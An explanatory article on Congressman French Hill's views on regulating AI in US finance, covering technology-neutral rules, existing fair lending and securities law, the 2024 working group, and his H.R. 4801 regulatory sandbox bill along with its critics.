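# French Hill on regulating artificial intelligence in finance

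## Who French Hill is and how AI in US finance is already regulated

French Hill is a Republican congressman from central Arkansas who has chaired the US House Financial Services Committee since January 2025. The committee drafts federal law on banking, securities, insurance and housing finance, and it oversees the agencies that enforce that law. Hill believes that existing law and regulators should govern artificial intelligence (AI) in finance, that firms should have room to experiment, and that Congress does not need to create an AI agency or a separate set of AI rules for the industry.

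The dispute over that view centers on technology-neutral rules, regulatory sandboxes and preemption. Technology-neutral rules govern an activity such as lending in the same way whatever tool a firm uses. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under waived or modified rules. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Hill's counterpart in most of these arguments is Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, though the two agree on more than their public exchanges might suggest.

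### From a Little Rock bank to the committee chair

Hill worked on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee in the 1980s and at the Treasury under President George H. W. Bush. He later founded Delta Trust and Banking Corporation in Little Rock and ran it until Simmons Bank bought it in 2014. He joined the House in January 2015.

Hill's work on AI began well before ChatGPT. He was the senior Republican on the committee's AI task force in the 2019–2020 Congress, when Waters chaired the committee. In 2023–2024 he chaired the subcommittee that handles digital assets and financial technology, and from that post he led a bipartisan AI working group with Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat (House Financial Services Committee, 2024). The committee published the group's staff report, *AI Innovation Explored*, in July 2024. Hill also sat on a separate AI task force for the whole House. As chairman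 of the full committee, he has sponsored H.R. 4801, which would require each federal financial regulator to run a sandbox.

Hill nearly lost his seat in November 2026. He received 127,649 votes to Democrat Chris Jones's 123,567, according to the official count in the governor's proclamation, as reported in Newsroom America's *Sanders Declares Arkansas Congressional Election Results* (2026). His margin was about 1.6 percentage points, down from almost 18 two years earlier.

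He will still lose the chair, because Democrats won the House and take control in January 2027. Waters is the favorite to replace him, but her party had not decided by early December. On December 5 Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that Waters, who is 88, was asking Democrats to let her chair the committee for two final years. Sean Casten of Illinois is running against her. Lobbyists regard him as the underdog, according to American Banker's *Q&A* (2026), and Waters has the support of the Congressional Black Caucus and many senior committee members. Wu and Mueller (2026), in *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash*, reported in October that the party's leaders were not taking sides. The contest goes first to the Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, which votes on committee assignments, according to Roll Call's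 *‘Tough road’ seen for Waters’ rivals at Financial Services* (2026).

Waters and Casten both belonged to the 2024 working group, so either would come to AI with some of the same background as Hill. Waters told American Banker that oversight would be the committee's top mission, and she listed AI among the subjects she wants to take up. Passing new laws would be harder, since Democrats lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto.

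### Who supervises what

In the United States, oversight of AI is divided by sector. No agency regulates AI as such, but the agency already responsible for an industry also supervises that industry's use of AI. Finance has no single regulator either. Seven federal financial regulators are relevant here, and the states also do a good deal of the regulating.

| Regulator | What it supervises |
|---|---|
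| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks, and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Banks with a national charter |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System; it also insures bank deposits |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | Federally chartered credit unions; it also insures deposits at most credit unions |
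| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Stock exchanges, brokers, larger investment advisers and what public companies tell investors |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer-law compliance at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and at many lenders that are not banks |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, and the Federal Home Loan Banks |
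| State agencies | State-chartered banks and credit unions, licensed lenders that are not banks, insurance, and part of the securities business |

These regulators' jurisdictions overlap. A large state-chartered bank answers to its state banking department, the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and the CFPB. An online lender without a bank charter may have no bank regulator and answer only to state licensing authorities and the CFPB. Congress has left insurance mostly to the states, so an insurer that prices policies with AI deals mainly with state insurance commissioners. Financial regulators usually don't directly supervise the software company that built the model. Bank regulators can examine some firms that provide services to banks, but they mostly influence a model's developer through its customers.

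Among other federal bodies, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces fair housing law, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network handles money-laundering rules. In March 2024 the Treasury warned that regulation could become fragmented as state, federal and international authorities each began to write their own AI guidelines.

### The laws that already reach AI

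Congress passed most of the relevant statutes decades before machine learning was common in lending. They apply to AI because they regulate activities, such as rejecting a mortgage application, whatever technology a lender uses.

Suppose a mortgage lender's model scores an applicant as too risky and the lender turns her down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender may not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, marital status or age, and it must tell her the specific reasons for the refusal. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also applies because the loan is for a home, and it adds protection for people with disabilities and families with children. These two statutes are the core of fair lending law. If the model drew on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her the right to know that and to dispute mistakes in the file. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits what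 the lender may do with her financial data.

The duty to give reasons especially constrains the use of AI. CFPB officials told the working group in 2024 that a lender who cannot explain a refusal by an AI system is violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On that reading, a lender cannot defend itself by saying the model is too complex to explain. But a lender can give an accurate reason, such as a short credit history, even when the model as a whole works against one racial group. No single applicant's letter would reveal this, so someone has to test the model across many applicants.

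General consumer protection law covers much of the rest. The CFPB can act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, such as misstating a fee, whether a company uses a chatbot or a human agent. Debt collectors who send AI-written messages must still follow the ordinary debt collection rules.

Existing securities fraud law covers companies that lie to investors about their AI. The working group heard about "AI washing", which means selling a product as AI when it relies heavily on human labor or does less than the seller claims. In July 2023 the SEC also proposed requiring brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use on investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

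Bank regulators also issue supervisory guidance, which tells banks what examiners will look for. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC said banks should test models before use, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and keep checking them afterwards. In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on outside suppliers, which says a bank stays responsible for any service it buys in. Such guidance matters a great deal day to day, but it is the least settled part of the existing law on AI because it lacks the force of a statute and the agencies can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Congress.

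### What Hill and Waters have agreed on

The working group began in January 2024, when Waters and Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, then the committee's chairman, appointed six members from each party. It held six roundtables between January 31 and May 16. Two were with regulators, and the others covered capital markets, housing and insurance, banks and nonbank firms, and national security. Some members also visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

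The regulators said that anyone using AI must still comply with anti-discrimination and consumer protection law, and several called this expectation "tech-neutral." They agreed less on whether current law is sufficient. Some agencies told members they needed no new legislation, some thought it could help, and some expected gaps to appear as AI spread. Several agencies also said they had trouble hiring technical staff on their current budgets, which is a problem for any plan that relies on existing regulators to oversee AI.

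One industry participant reported that AI underwriting models had raised loan approvals by 20 to 40 percent across groups that fair lending law protects, and by 177 percent for Black applicants. Another lender reported approving 40 percent more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers than traditional credit scores would have allowed. Such gains are plausible because a model that can weigh rent payments and cash flow may find good borrowers whom a conventional score misses. But committee staff recorded these figures without naming the firms or giving a baseline, and a large percentage rise can start from a very small number. Also, only three of the 29 outside participants whom staff listed were advocates for investors, consumers or civil rights.

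The firms also volunteered limits on their use of AI. Several panelists thought it wrong to let AI alone make consequential decisions on credit or mortgages. Many firms kept generative AI, the kind that produces text, away from customers because it sometimes invents things. This was in the spring of 2024, and the systems have improved a great deal since. Small banks depend on outside suppliers for their AI and may not know how the models work. Federal Reserve officials worried about a "monoculture of models", in which many institutions rely on the same few providers and so make the same mistake at once. Staff pointed to the flash crash of 2010, when trading firms with similar algorithms sold at the same time and helped push the stock market down 9 percent in minutes.

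There was also a complaint that financial institutions were hesitant to adopt new AI models for spotting suspicious transactions without some sign of approval from their regulators, a concern that anticipates Hill's sandbox bill.

Staff drew six conclusions for the committee:

- lead the oversight of AI in finance and housing;
- make sure regulators enforce existing law, including anti-discrimination law, and look for gaps in it;
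- give regulators the right focus and tools, perhaps including a chief AI officer at each agency;
- keep working on data privacy law;
- study the effect on jobs;
- maintain American leadership in AI.

Both parties backed the House Financial Services Committee's announcement, but they emphasized different priorities. Hill stressed innovation, privacy and finding gaps in existing law, while Waters stressed "equity, fairness, and privacy" and expected the committee to start writing legislation.

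The task force for the whole House reached similar conclusions that December. Its 24 members, half from each party, favored regulating AI sector by sector, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations in the report, which is more than 250 pages long. On finance, National Law Review's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports the members' warning that automated decision tools trained on flawed or biased data can cause harm. The members also wanted regulators to let firms adopt AI responsibly and to avoid rules that keep small firms from using it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional task force recommends favorable regulatory environment for AI adoption* (2024).

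The committee's most recent joint statement came under Hill's chairmanship. In January 2026 Lynch and Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1007* (2026), a "sense of the House" resolution, which expresses an opinion but is not binding. The committee approved it 54–0 on January 22. Legilist's *HRES 1007* (2026) lists its placement on the House Calendar on March 19 as the last step. The version the committee sent to the House, in Bill Sponsor's *House Simple Resolution 1007* (2026), keeps all eleven original points.

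Much of the resolution's wording follows the 2024 staff conclusions, which wanted regulators to enforce existing law and "assess regulatory gaps". The resolution keeps both and adds "ineffective regulations" to the things regulators should look for. It also supports regulators in weighing innovation and cost before they issue AI rules, and it opposes any framework that burdens smaller firms disproportionately. It does not include the idea of a chief AI officer at each agency. Democrats could vote for the text because of the gaps and Republicans because of the burdens, without agreeing on which existing rules are too weak and which are too heavy, and this probably helps explain the 54 votes.

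Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had testified before the committee on discrimination and manipulation by AI, also supported the resolution in its letter to Hill and Waters, *Comment on House Financial Services Committee Markup for Jan. 22, 2026* (2026). In the same letter, it opposed sandboxes, which it called "liability shields", and any federal rollback of state AI rules. It also accused President Trump of the "decimation" of the CFPB, the agency that would have to do much of the enforcing.

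## Technology-neutral rules enforced by existing regulators

Hill wants technology-neutral rules and sector-specific oversight, meaning that each industry's existing regulator supervises its use of AI. A government can adopt one without the other. The European Union, for example, has written rules specifically for AI that scores borrowers, but it leaves financial supervisors to enforce them on banks.

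Lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. This duty is technology-neutral because it applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. A requirement that lenders using machine learning hire an outside auditor would be technology-specific. A technology-neutral rule can be very strict, whereas deregulation would mean weakening or dropping the duty to give reasons. A single AI regulator would check both a lender's model and a hospital's diagnostic software. It could pool scarce technical staff but would know less about lending than a bank regulator does.

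Patrick McHenry, Hill's predecessor as chairman, told a hearing on July 23, 2024 that American financial regulations "are technology neutral and should remain that way" (House Financial Services Committee, 2024). Three weeks later, Hill and six other Republicans took the same position in a letter to the Treasury (House Financial Services Committee, 2024). They warned against "horizontal, cross-economy approaches" and asked that each industry's main regulator keep its authority "to proceed in a technology-neutral manner". They also wrote that regulators should make firms comply with existing laws.

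Some critics see little difference between this approach and deregulation. In *Sandbox or Quicksand*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Cazarín (2025) accused Hill's committee of preparing to let technology companies team up with banks "with almost no oversight". Hill also wants lighter regulation in many areas, but that is a separate preference.

### Hill's argument

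Hill argues that AI is a tool. In July 2024 he told The Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, that lenders must comply with fair lending, credit reporting, insurance and housing law whether they use "a piece of parchment and a quill pen" or a machine learning model. The Ripon Society's *Hill Leads Effort to Ensure the Federal Government Helps* also records his view that AI makes human lenders and compliance officers more effective but leaves the decisions to them. He said that the firm, "not some anonymous algorithm", stays responsible.

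A separate AI code looks redundant if AI is a tool and finance already has rules for what firms do with their tools. Industry witnesses have backed Hill on this. Nasdaq's chief legal officer, John Zecca, told lawmakers to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology, according to Law360's *Lawmakers Agree On Flexibility To Monitor AI In Finance*. But he also expected gaps to develop over time.

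Hill also thinks regulators should work from principles rather than detailed rules. A principle might require a bank to test a model before relying on it, whereas a detailed rule might specify the test and require the bank to repeat it every 90 days. Principles can apply to technology that nobody foresaw, but they leave banks less certain about what an examiner will accept. Hill said he learned this from the regulators at the 2024 roundtables, who had no plans to tell "bank A, you can't use AI in your business".

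Hill was much more critical of the same regulators on other matters. At a December 2023 hearing covered in PYMNTS's *On Capitol Hill, Regulators Say AI Illustrates Financial Innovation’s Rewards and Risks*, he said that agencies could stop innovation "dead in its tracks". In a later speech, covered by American Banker, he complained that the Federal Reserve was making banks seek preapproval to work with financial technology companies, which he called "a serious overreach". He thought banks should document how they manage risk and examiners should review the documents afterwards. Hill overstated the policy. The Fed had announced closer supervision of such partnerships in August 2023, but its formal preapproval process covered only certain dealings in digital dollar tokens. Still, the complaint shows that he would oversee AI by having examiners check what banks have done rather than making banks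 ask permission first. This works well if examiners can see the harm and the bank can undo it.

Hill also ties his approach to competition. When he introduced H.R. 4801 in 2025, he called it "key to keeping the U.S. at the forefront" of AI in finance, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. At a hearing on December 10, 2025, he compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, saying that Congress had navigated the uncertainties of that era and that now "we must view AI as an opportunity, not a threat". PYMNTS's *Capitol Hill Confronts AI’s Growing Grip on Financial Services* also quotes his hope that finding "gaps and obstacles" in regulation would let innovation flourish.

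The comparison helps Hill less than it seems to, because Congress passed several internet-specific laws in those years, including a shield for websites against liability for what their users post (1996) and privacy rules for children's data (1998). In 2000 it had to pass a law to make the rules more neutral, providing that a contract is not invalid merely because someone signed it electronically. Public Citizen's *From Principles to Policy* draws the opposite lesson from the period that followed, arguing that Congress spent years deferring to the promises of social media companies and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

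Hill and his critics also define regulatory gaps differently. In the House Financial Services Committee's *From Principles to Policy* (2025), a memo for the December hearing, his staff proposed looking for places "where gaps may create uncertainty or hinder innovation". A consumer advocate is more likely to mean a harm that no rule prevents.

### When a model refuses a loan

Suppose an online lender without a bank charter uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model uses an applicant's credit file, his bank transactions and the type of phone he applied on, and it rejects his application.

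Because the loan is not for a home, the Fair Housing Act is unlikely to apply, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main law that applies. The lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It must give the specific main reasons or tell him that he can ask for them, and it can't just say that he failed to reach the required score. If it used a credit score, it must also tell him the score and which credit bureau supplied the information.

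Finding the true reasons takes some work. The lender could see how many points an applicant lost on each question of an old-fashioned scorecard, but with a machine learning model, the lender typically estimates how much each input raised or lowered the applicant's result and reports the ones that lowered it most. When inputs interact, two reasonable estimation methods can produce different lists, so a lender may in good faith send a notice that does not quite describe what the model did.

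In 2023 the CFPB issued guidance to lenders stating its view that complexity is no excuse. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, told Hill's committee in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025) that the government had since revoked the guidance. The statute still requires specific reasons, so lenders have the same basic duty, but they are less sure how strictly the CFPB will interpret it.

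Discrimination is harder to detect than a bad notice because it can't be identified from a single refusal. Turner Lee pointed out that lenders can use details such as an applicant's email provider or whether he capitalizes his name. These details may both predict repayment and act as proxies for race.

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race or another protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a seemingly neutral practice that hurts a protected group without sufficient justification. A model that doesn't use an applicant's race as an input will usually raise the second problem. Gorfine (2025), in *Written Statement of Daniel S. Gorfine*, told the same hearing as Turner Lee that a lender whose model has a disparate impact must look for a less discriminatory alternative. Gorfine is a former chief innovation officer of the Commodity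 Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, and he largely supports Hill's approach. But federal support for the protection he described was already declining. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and that November the CFPB moved to rewrite its rules so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact.

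The CFPB is also the main federal supervisor of many lenders like this one, and the Federal Trade Commission shares enforcement. The Trump administration ordered the CFPB to stop work in February 2025. Congress then cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half, though Hill's committee had proposed a deeper cut. By September, Turner Lee was describing the bureau as "downsized".

On the day of Hill's December 2025 hearing, the CFPB held its first public event under acting director Russell Vought. Officials there called the bureau's earlier fair lending enforcement "shameful" and "politically motivated", according to FedFin (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics. They said they were returning fair lending supervision to the job Congress gave it. One can doubt that the bureau will now look for bias in lenders' models, even if some of its earlier cases were bad.

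States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student loan company, which Turner Lee cited as an example of applying existing law to AI. The state alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent fair lending risks in its underwriting models, which put non-white and non-citizen applicants at a disadvantage. The case supports Hill's claim that existing laws can apply to AI models, but enforcement depends heavily on an official who is willing to bring a case, and applicants in other states may not have one.

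Hill's quill-pen remark is therefore right about the lender's duty, but it doesn't address how regulators would detect violations. Supporters of his approach have good reason to want a well-funded CFPB, or another agency with the staff and the will to test models. But Hill has helped shrink the CFPB, which would do much of this testing.

### The SEC's rule for predictive software

Hill's side opposes rules like the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. The proposal addressed situations like a trading app learning which prompts get customers to trade. If the broker earns money on each trade, the app may learn to encourage trades that are bad for the customer, even if nobody at the firm intended it.

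Existing rules require brokers to make recommendations in the customer's best interest, and firms can handle many conflicts of interest by disclosing or reducing them. According to TechFinitive's *AI regulation will hurt financial firms, says Ted Cruz*, the SEC wanted to go further when the conflict arose from software that optimizes or predicts, by requiring firms to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

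Thirteen trade and industry groups asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, and Senators Ted Cruz and Bill Hagerty introduced a bill to block it, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Senate bill would block SEC rule to regulate technology in financial services* reports. Republicans also raised concerns at the December 2023 hearing that Hill chaired, according to FedFin's *HFSC GOP Grills Regulators Over Novel Activities, Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*. The SEC dropped the proposal in June 2025.

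Gorfine gave two main objections. The definition of the technology was so broad that it included software that firms had used for years. The rule would also have treated a firm with newer tools more harshly than one whose brokers cheated people by telephone, even though phone calls can be harder to trace.

The first objection is convincing. The second overlooks that a dishonest broker can call only a limited number of people in a day, while an app can steer millions of customers at once and adjust to each of them. But the SEC could have addressed that without singling out predictive software, by setting a stricter standard for any conflict of interest that affects a very large number of investors, whatever the cause. That rule would have been technology-neutral and tougher than the existing one, and the industry would probably have fought it too.

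### Gaps that existing rules may leave

Opacity is the most familiar worry. Turner Lee argued that if lenders and developers do not fully understand a model's decisions, consumers will be refused credit without a proper explanation. She wanted firms to disclose their use of AI even when a human makes the final decision. Gorfine replied, in effect, that critics should compare AI with what it replaces. Traditional credit scores also correlate with race, and a lender can search for a model that predicts about as well with less disparity. This is a good answer when the lender runs that search and a regulator checks it.

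AI agents make Hill's argument harder to defend. He described a tool that leaves decisions to "the boss, to the person, to the human", and in July 2024 he added that the technology was "not ready for prime time". By late 2026, agents could carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent moves a customer's savings or answers a fraud complaint, the bank is still liable, but there may be no human decision for an examiner to review. Turner Lee warned that fully autonomous systems might raise new questions about liability.

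Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that bank regulators spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because the technology is changing so fast, but argues that banks must still confront the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less concerned. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) writes that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

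Harker may well be right about the tools. But leaving agents out of guidance that covers other models is a distinction based on technology. The omission doesn't exempt banks from any law, and it may be a sensible way to avoid rules that would soon be out of date, but it leaves principles least developed for the systems that traditional supervision fits worst. The Federal Reserve doesn't seem eager to steer banks either. Its top regulator, Michelle Bowman, said in July that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

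Existing supervision may also be poorly suited to the "monoculture of models" that worried Federal Reserve officials in 2024. In their letter that year, Hill and his colleagues presented outside AI suppliers mainly as a benefit to small banks and asked regulators to judge each institution "on a case-by-case basis". But a weakness shared by many banks can look minor when examiners review each bank separately. Hill's committee acknowledged the issue in the preamble to its January 2026 resolution, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which mentions both herding and growing reliance on third parties. The NCUA also lacks the power to examine technology companies that serve credit unions, although bank regulators can examine those that serve banks. Congress could close this gap without writing a separate AI code.

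Democrats have lately worried as much about how AI companies raise money as about how banks use AI. On October 29, 2026, Waters and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a resolution against bailing out companies or executives if an AI bubble bursts. "If it all comes crashing down they should not expect taxpayers to rescue them," Waters said. The sponsors warned of trillions of dollars in debt, much of it owed to lightly supervised private lenders. They also said federal regulators had "avoided applying robust scrutiny and oversight" to AI firms' complicated financing. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar Lead* (2026) lists 11 other Democrats as supporters.

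Whether or not there is a bubble, this risk doesn't call for special AI rules, because regulators would worry about any industry that borrowed so much from lenders they had little information about. The Democrats again complain that regulators are not using the authority they have. Republicans and Democrats both expressed worries about AI when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to Hill's committee in September, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

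### Would stricter rules cost the United States its lead?

Hill's claim about competitiveness is plausible, but he and his allies have offered little evidence for it. Gorfine told Congress that American institutions "frequently report" that examiners block AI with vague and endless questions. His source was the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. He also cited a Government Accountability Office finding that federal financial regulators lack relevant technology skills. That finding makes the complaint more believable, since an examiner who doesn't understand a model may find it safest to keep asking questions.

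Other evidence suggests that regulation was not the main obstacle. Turner Lee cited a forecast that the financial sector's spending on AI would rise from $35 billion in 2023 to $97 billion by 2027. The forecast does not compare countries, but it doesn't suggest that Biden-era rules had stopped the industry from investing in AI. In 2024, Hill and his colleagues said firms had been slower to adopt generative AI than older machine learning because of the firms' own concerns about whether the models were explainable and reliable.

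The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Much of this resembles the guidance on models that American regulators give large banks, but the AI Act is binding law and applies to developers before they put a system on the market. It also covers types of online lenders that American bank examiners do not inspect.

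This will cost European lenders something, and probably small ones the most. But the credit-scoring duties were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so they can hardly explain any lead that American firms already had. Testing Hill's claim would require comparing loan losses and wrongful refusals, as well as AI adoption, at similar lenders on both sides of the Atlantic after the rules take effect.

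### Where Hill wants action on AI

Hill does support some AI-specific measures. The AI PLAN Act, a bill from the Republican Zach Nunn and the Democrat Jim Himes, would require the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments to develop a strategy against the use of AI in financial crime, including fraud and the spread of misinformation. Hill's committee approved it 52–0 on May 13, 2026. "We cannot fight a 21st-century threat with 20th-century tools," he said that day, according to ACA International (2026), a trade group for debt collectors. The committee reported the bill to the House on June 24 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act*, 2026).

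The unanimous vote is unsurprising because the bill targets criminals, requires government departments to write a plan, and gives financial firms no new duties.

On June 9 Hill and Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, wrote to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about its proposed rule on money laundering. They put the industry's compliance costs at $59 billion a year and complained that banks file tens of millions of reports of little value to the police. They argued that AI could help banks find the cases that matter, but that regulators had "all too often" discouraged it or required "parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale". Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that they asked FinCEN to encourage AI-driven monitoring in the final rule.

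Running the old and new systems side by side shows whether the new one misses suspicious payments that the old one would have caught. But a bank that must do so indefinitely pays for both and has little reason to switch. FinCEN could set a time limit, after which a bank could retire the old system if the new one had performed at least as well. That would address most of Hill's complaint, and the rule could cover any new monitoring system, whether or not it used AI.

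## The regulatory sandbox: Hill's bill to let financial firms test AI under waived rules

The term "regulatory sandbox" comes from programming, where a sandbox is a closed environment that keeps faulty code from damaging anything else. Financial sandboxes are less closed, because the tests usually involve real customers and money.

Hill's bill, H.R. 4801, would have each of the seven federal financial regulators run its sandbox through an office called an AI Innovation Lab. Hill and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the first version in August 2024, but it "failed to gain traction", according to FedScoop. They reintroduced the bill in July 2025, the same month the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for regulatory sandboxes.

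Global Relay's *Bipartisan bill seeks to promote AI in financial services via sandbox* describes what appears to be the 2024 version of the bill, under which a firm could ask for relief from a federal statute as well as from an agency's regulation. The 2025 version lets firms ask for relief only from regulations, which agencies write to fill in the details of statutes, so the statutes themselves would stay in force.

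### How a test would work

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, Hill's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025) would open the sandbox to any firm that one of the seven agencies regulates. A bank would apply to its main bank regulator, a broker to the SEC, and an online lender without a bank charter to the CFPB. The bill excludes insurance. A company that only develops AI models could not apply, but a bank could apply to test that company's model. The product must make "substantial use" of AI, but the bill does not define "substantial use".

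The firm must name the regulation it wants the agency to waive or modify and propose an "alternative compliance strategy", meaning another way to comply. It must explain why the alternative is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks. It must also propose an end date and limits on the test's size, and supply a business plan and an estimate of the economic impact.

The agency must approve the application if the firm shows that it is "more likely than not" to meet the bill's standards. Some of these are demanding, such as the requirement that the test not create a systemic risk to the financial system or a risk to national security. The standard for customers is looser. A firm need only show that the test would serve the public interest, improve access to a financial product, or promote consumer or investor protection. The firm's alternative to the waived rule does not have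 to protect customers as well as the rule did.

The agency has 120 days to decide and can extend the deadline by another 120. If it misses the deadline, the application is approved automatically. A rejected firm gets written reasons and 30 days' protection from enforcement over the proposed project. It can submit a similar application up to twice more.

During the test, the agency can enforce the waived regulation only as the alternative strategy provides. Every other rule still applies. The agencies can also still act against fraud and "unsafe or unsound" practices, the usual term for conduct that endangers a bank.

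A test must last at least a year, and the agency can extend it. There is no maximum length, although the scheme is supposed to be temporary. Tests in Britain's sandbox have typically lasted about six months. An agency can sue in federal court to stop a test early if it finds an immediate danger to consumers or investors, or a risk to financial markets, deposit insurance, money-laundering controls or national security.

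Each agency would report to Congress within two years of the bill becoming law, then annually for seven years. The reports would cover trends and lessons but could not name the firms, so outside researchers would find it hard to check whether a particular test had gone well.

### What the committee changed

The committee reported an amended bill to the House on June 24, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, 2026). In an August brief, Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, which opposes the bill, called the changes "very modest", but two of them matter.

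| Subject | As introduced, July 2025 | As reported, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a test | The agency can sue in federal court | The agency can also issue a cease-and-desist order against "unmitigable or irreparable harm" |
| CFPB's role in banks' tests | Generally could not enforce the waived regulation | Same powers as the other regulators |
| Managing risk | The firm explains how it would manage risks | The firm also describes applicable risk assessments, testing and monitoring |
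| Customers' data | No specific protection | Agencies may write privacy rules "as appropriate" |
| Cybersecurity | No provision | Acknowledges the risks from AI |
| Enforcement powers kept | Fraud, unsafe or unsound practices | Market manipulation as well |

The CFPB change closes a gap in the original text. The CFPB would have had to approve any waiver of its own rules, but once a bank's test began, it could have enforced those rules only if the bank's alternative strategy gave it a role. The other important change, on cease-and-desist orders, is relevant to the critics' best-known objection.

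### The case for the bill

A bank that is unsure how an examiner will react to a new model may not use it, even if the model is legal and better than the old one. The 2024 working group heard that financial institutions had this problem with models that spot suspicious transactions. A sandbox would give the bank an answer in advance, and the regulator could see how the model performs before writing general rules.

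The sponsors have made versions of this argument. In the House Financial Services Committee's announcement, Torres said the labs would give regulators "a safe and structured way to engage with cutting-edge technologies". Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, stressed "smart safeguards" and keeping American technology ahead. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who leads the Senate version, described "a controlled environment" for testing. Hill said the bill would ensure that agencies let regulated companies experiment.

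The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies and banks, backed Hill's bill on the day of the committee vote. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade group, described the bill's main goal as letting institutions test AI "without immediate fear of enforcement actions".

Learning from tests is probably the best reason to support a sandbox, but the bill as introduced does little to ensure that it happens. The bill would not require firms to compare their results with those of customers under the ordinary rules, or require an agency to reconsider a rule after a successful test.

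### One lender's test

Suppose an online lender without a bank charter wants to test an AI underwriting model. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give rejected applicants the main reasons for its decision. The lender would rather tell them what would have changed the result, such as keeping $400 more in the bank, and applicants might well find that more useful.

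The lender asks the CFPB to modify the rule for 18 months and 20,000 applicants. Its proposed alternative strategy is to send the new explanations and have an outside auditor check a sample each month.

The CFPB could approve this with conditions, such as a pause if the auditor finds too many wrong explanations. But the bureau is short of staff, and if it fails to decide within 240 days, the test goes ahead without any conditions from the bureau.

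The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still require specific reasons and forbid discrimination. If the model discriminated against older applicants, the CFPB could act as usual, because the waiver covers only the notices.

Suppose the auditor finds in the sixth month that a quarter of the explanations are wrong, and some applicants have already saved the extra $400, applied again and been refused. It would be hard to call this an immediate danger, let alone irreparable harm, and it wouldn't be fraud if the lender believed its explanations. The CFPB could invoke the terms of the strategy or its separate power over deceptive practices, but it would have no clear power to withdraw the waiver just because the test was going badly.

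An underwriting test is probably most likely to fail through ordinary, correctable mistakes like this. Congress could deal with them by letting an agency suspend a waiver whenever the alternative isn't working as the firm promised.

### The advocates' objections

On December 10, 2025, 64 groups urged Hill and Waters to oppose the bill in a letter published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates, *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). A nearly identical letter from Americans for Financial Reform, *Oppose the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), had 90 signatories by May 12, 2026, the day before the committee voted. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund signed both, and the new signatories included a community group from Hill's state. Consumer Reports also signed both and wrote a separate letter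 objecting that firms could seek waivers from consumer protection laws while testing AI on customers.

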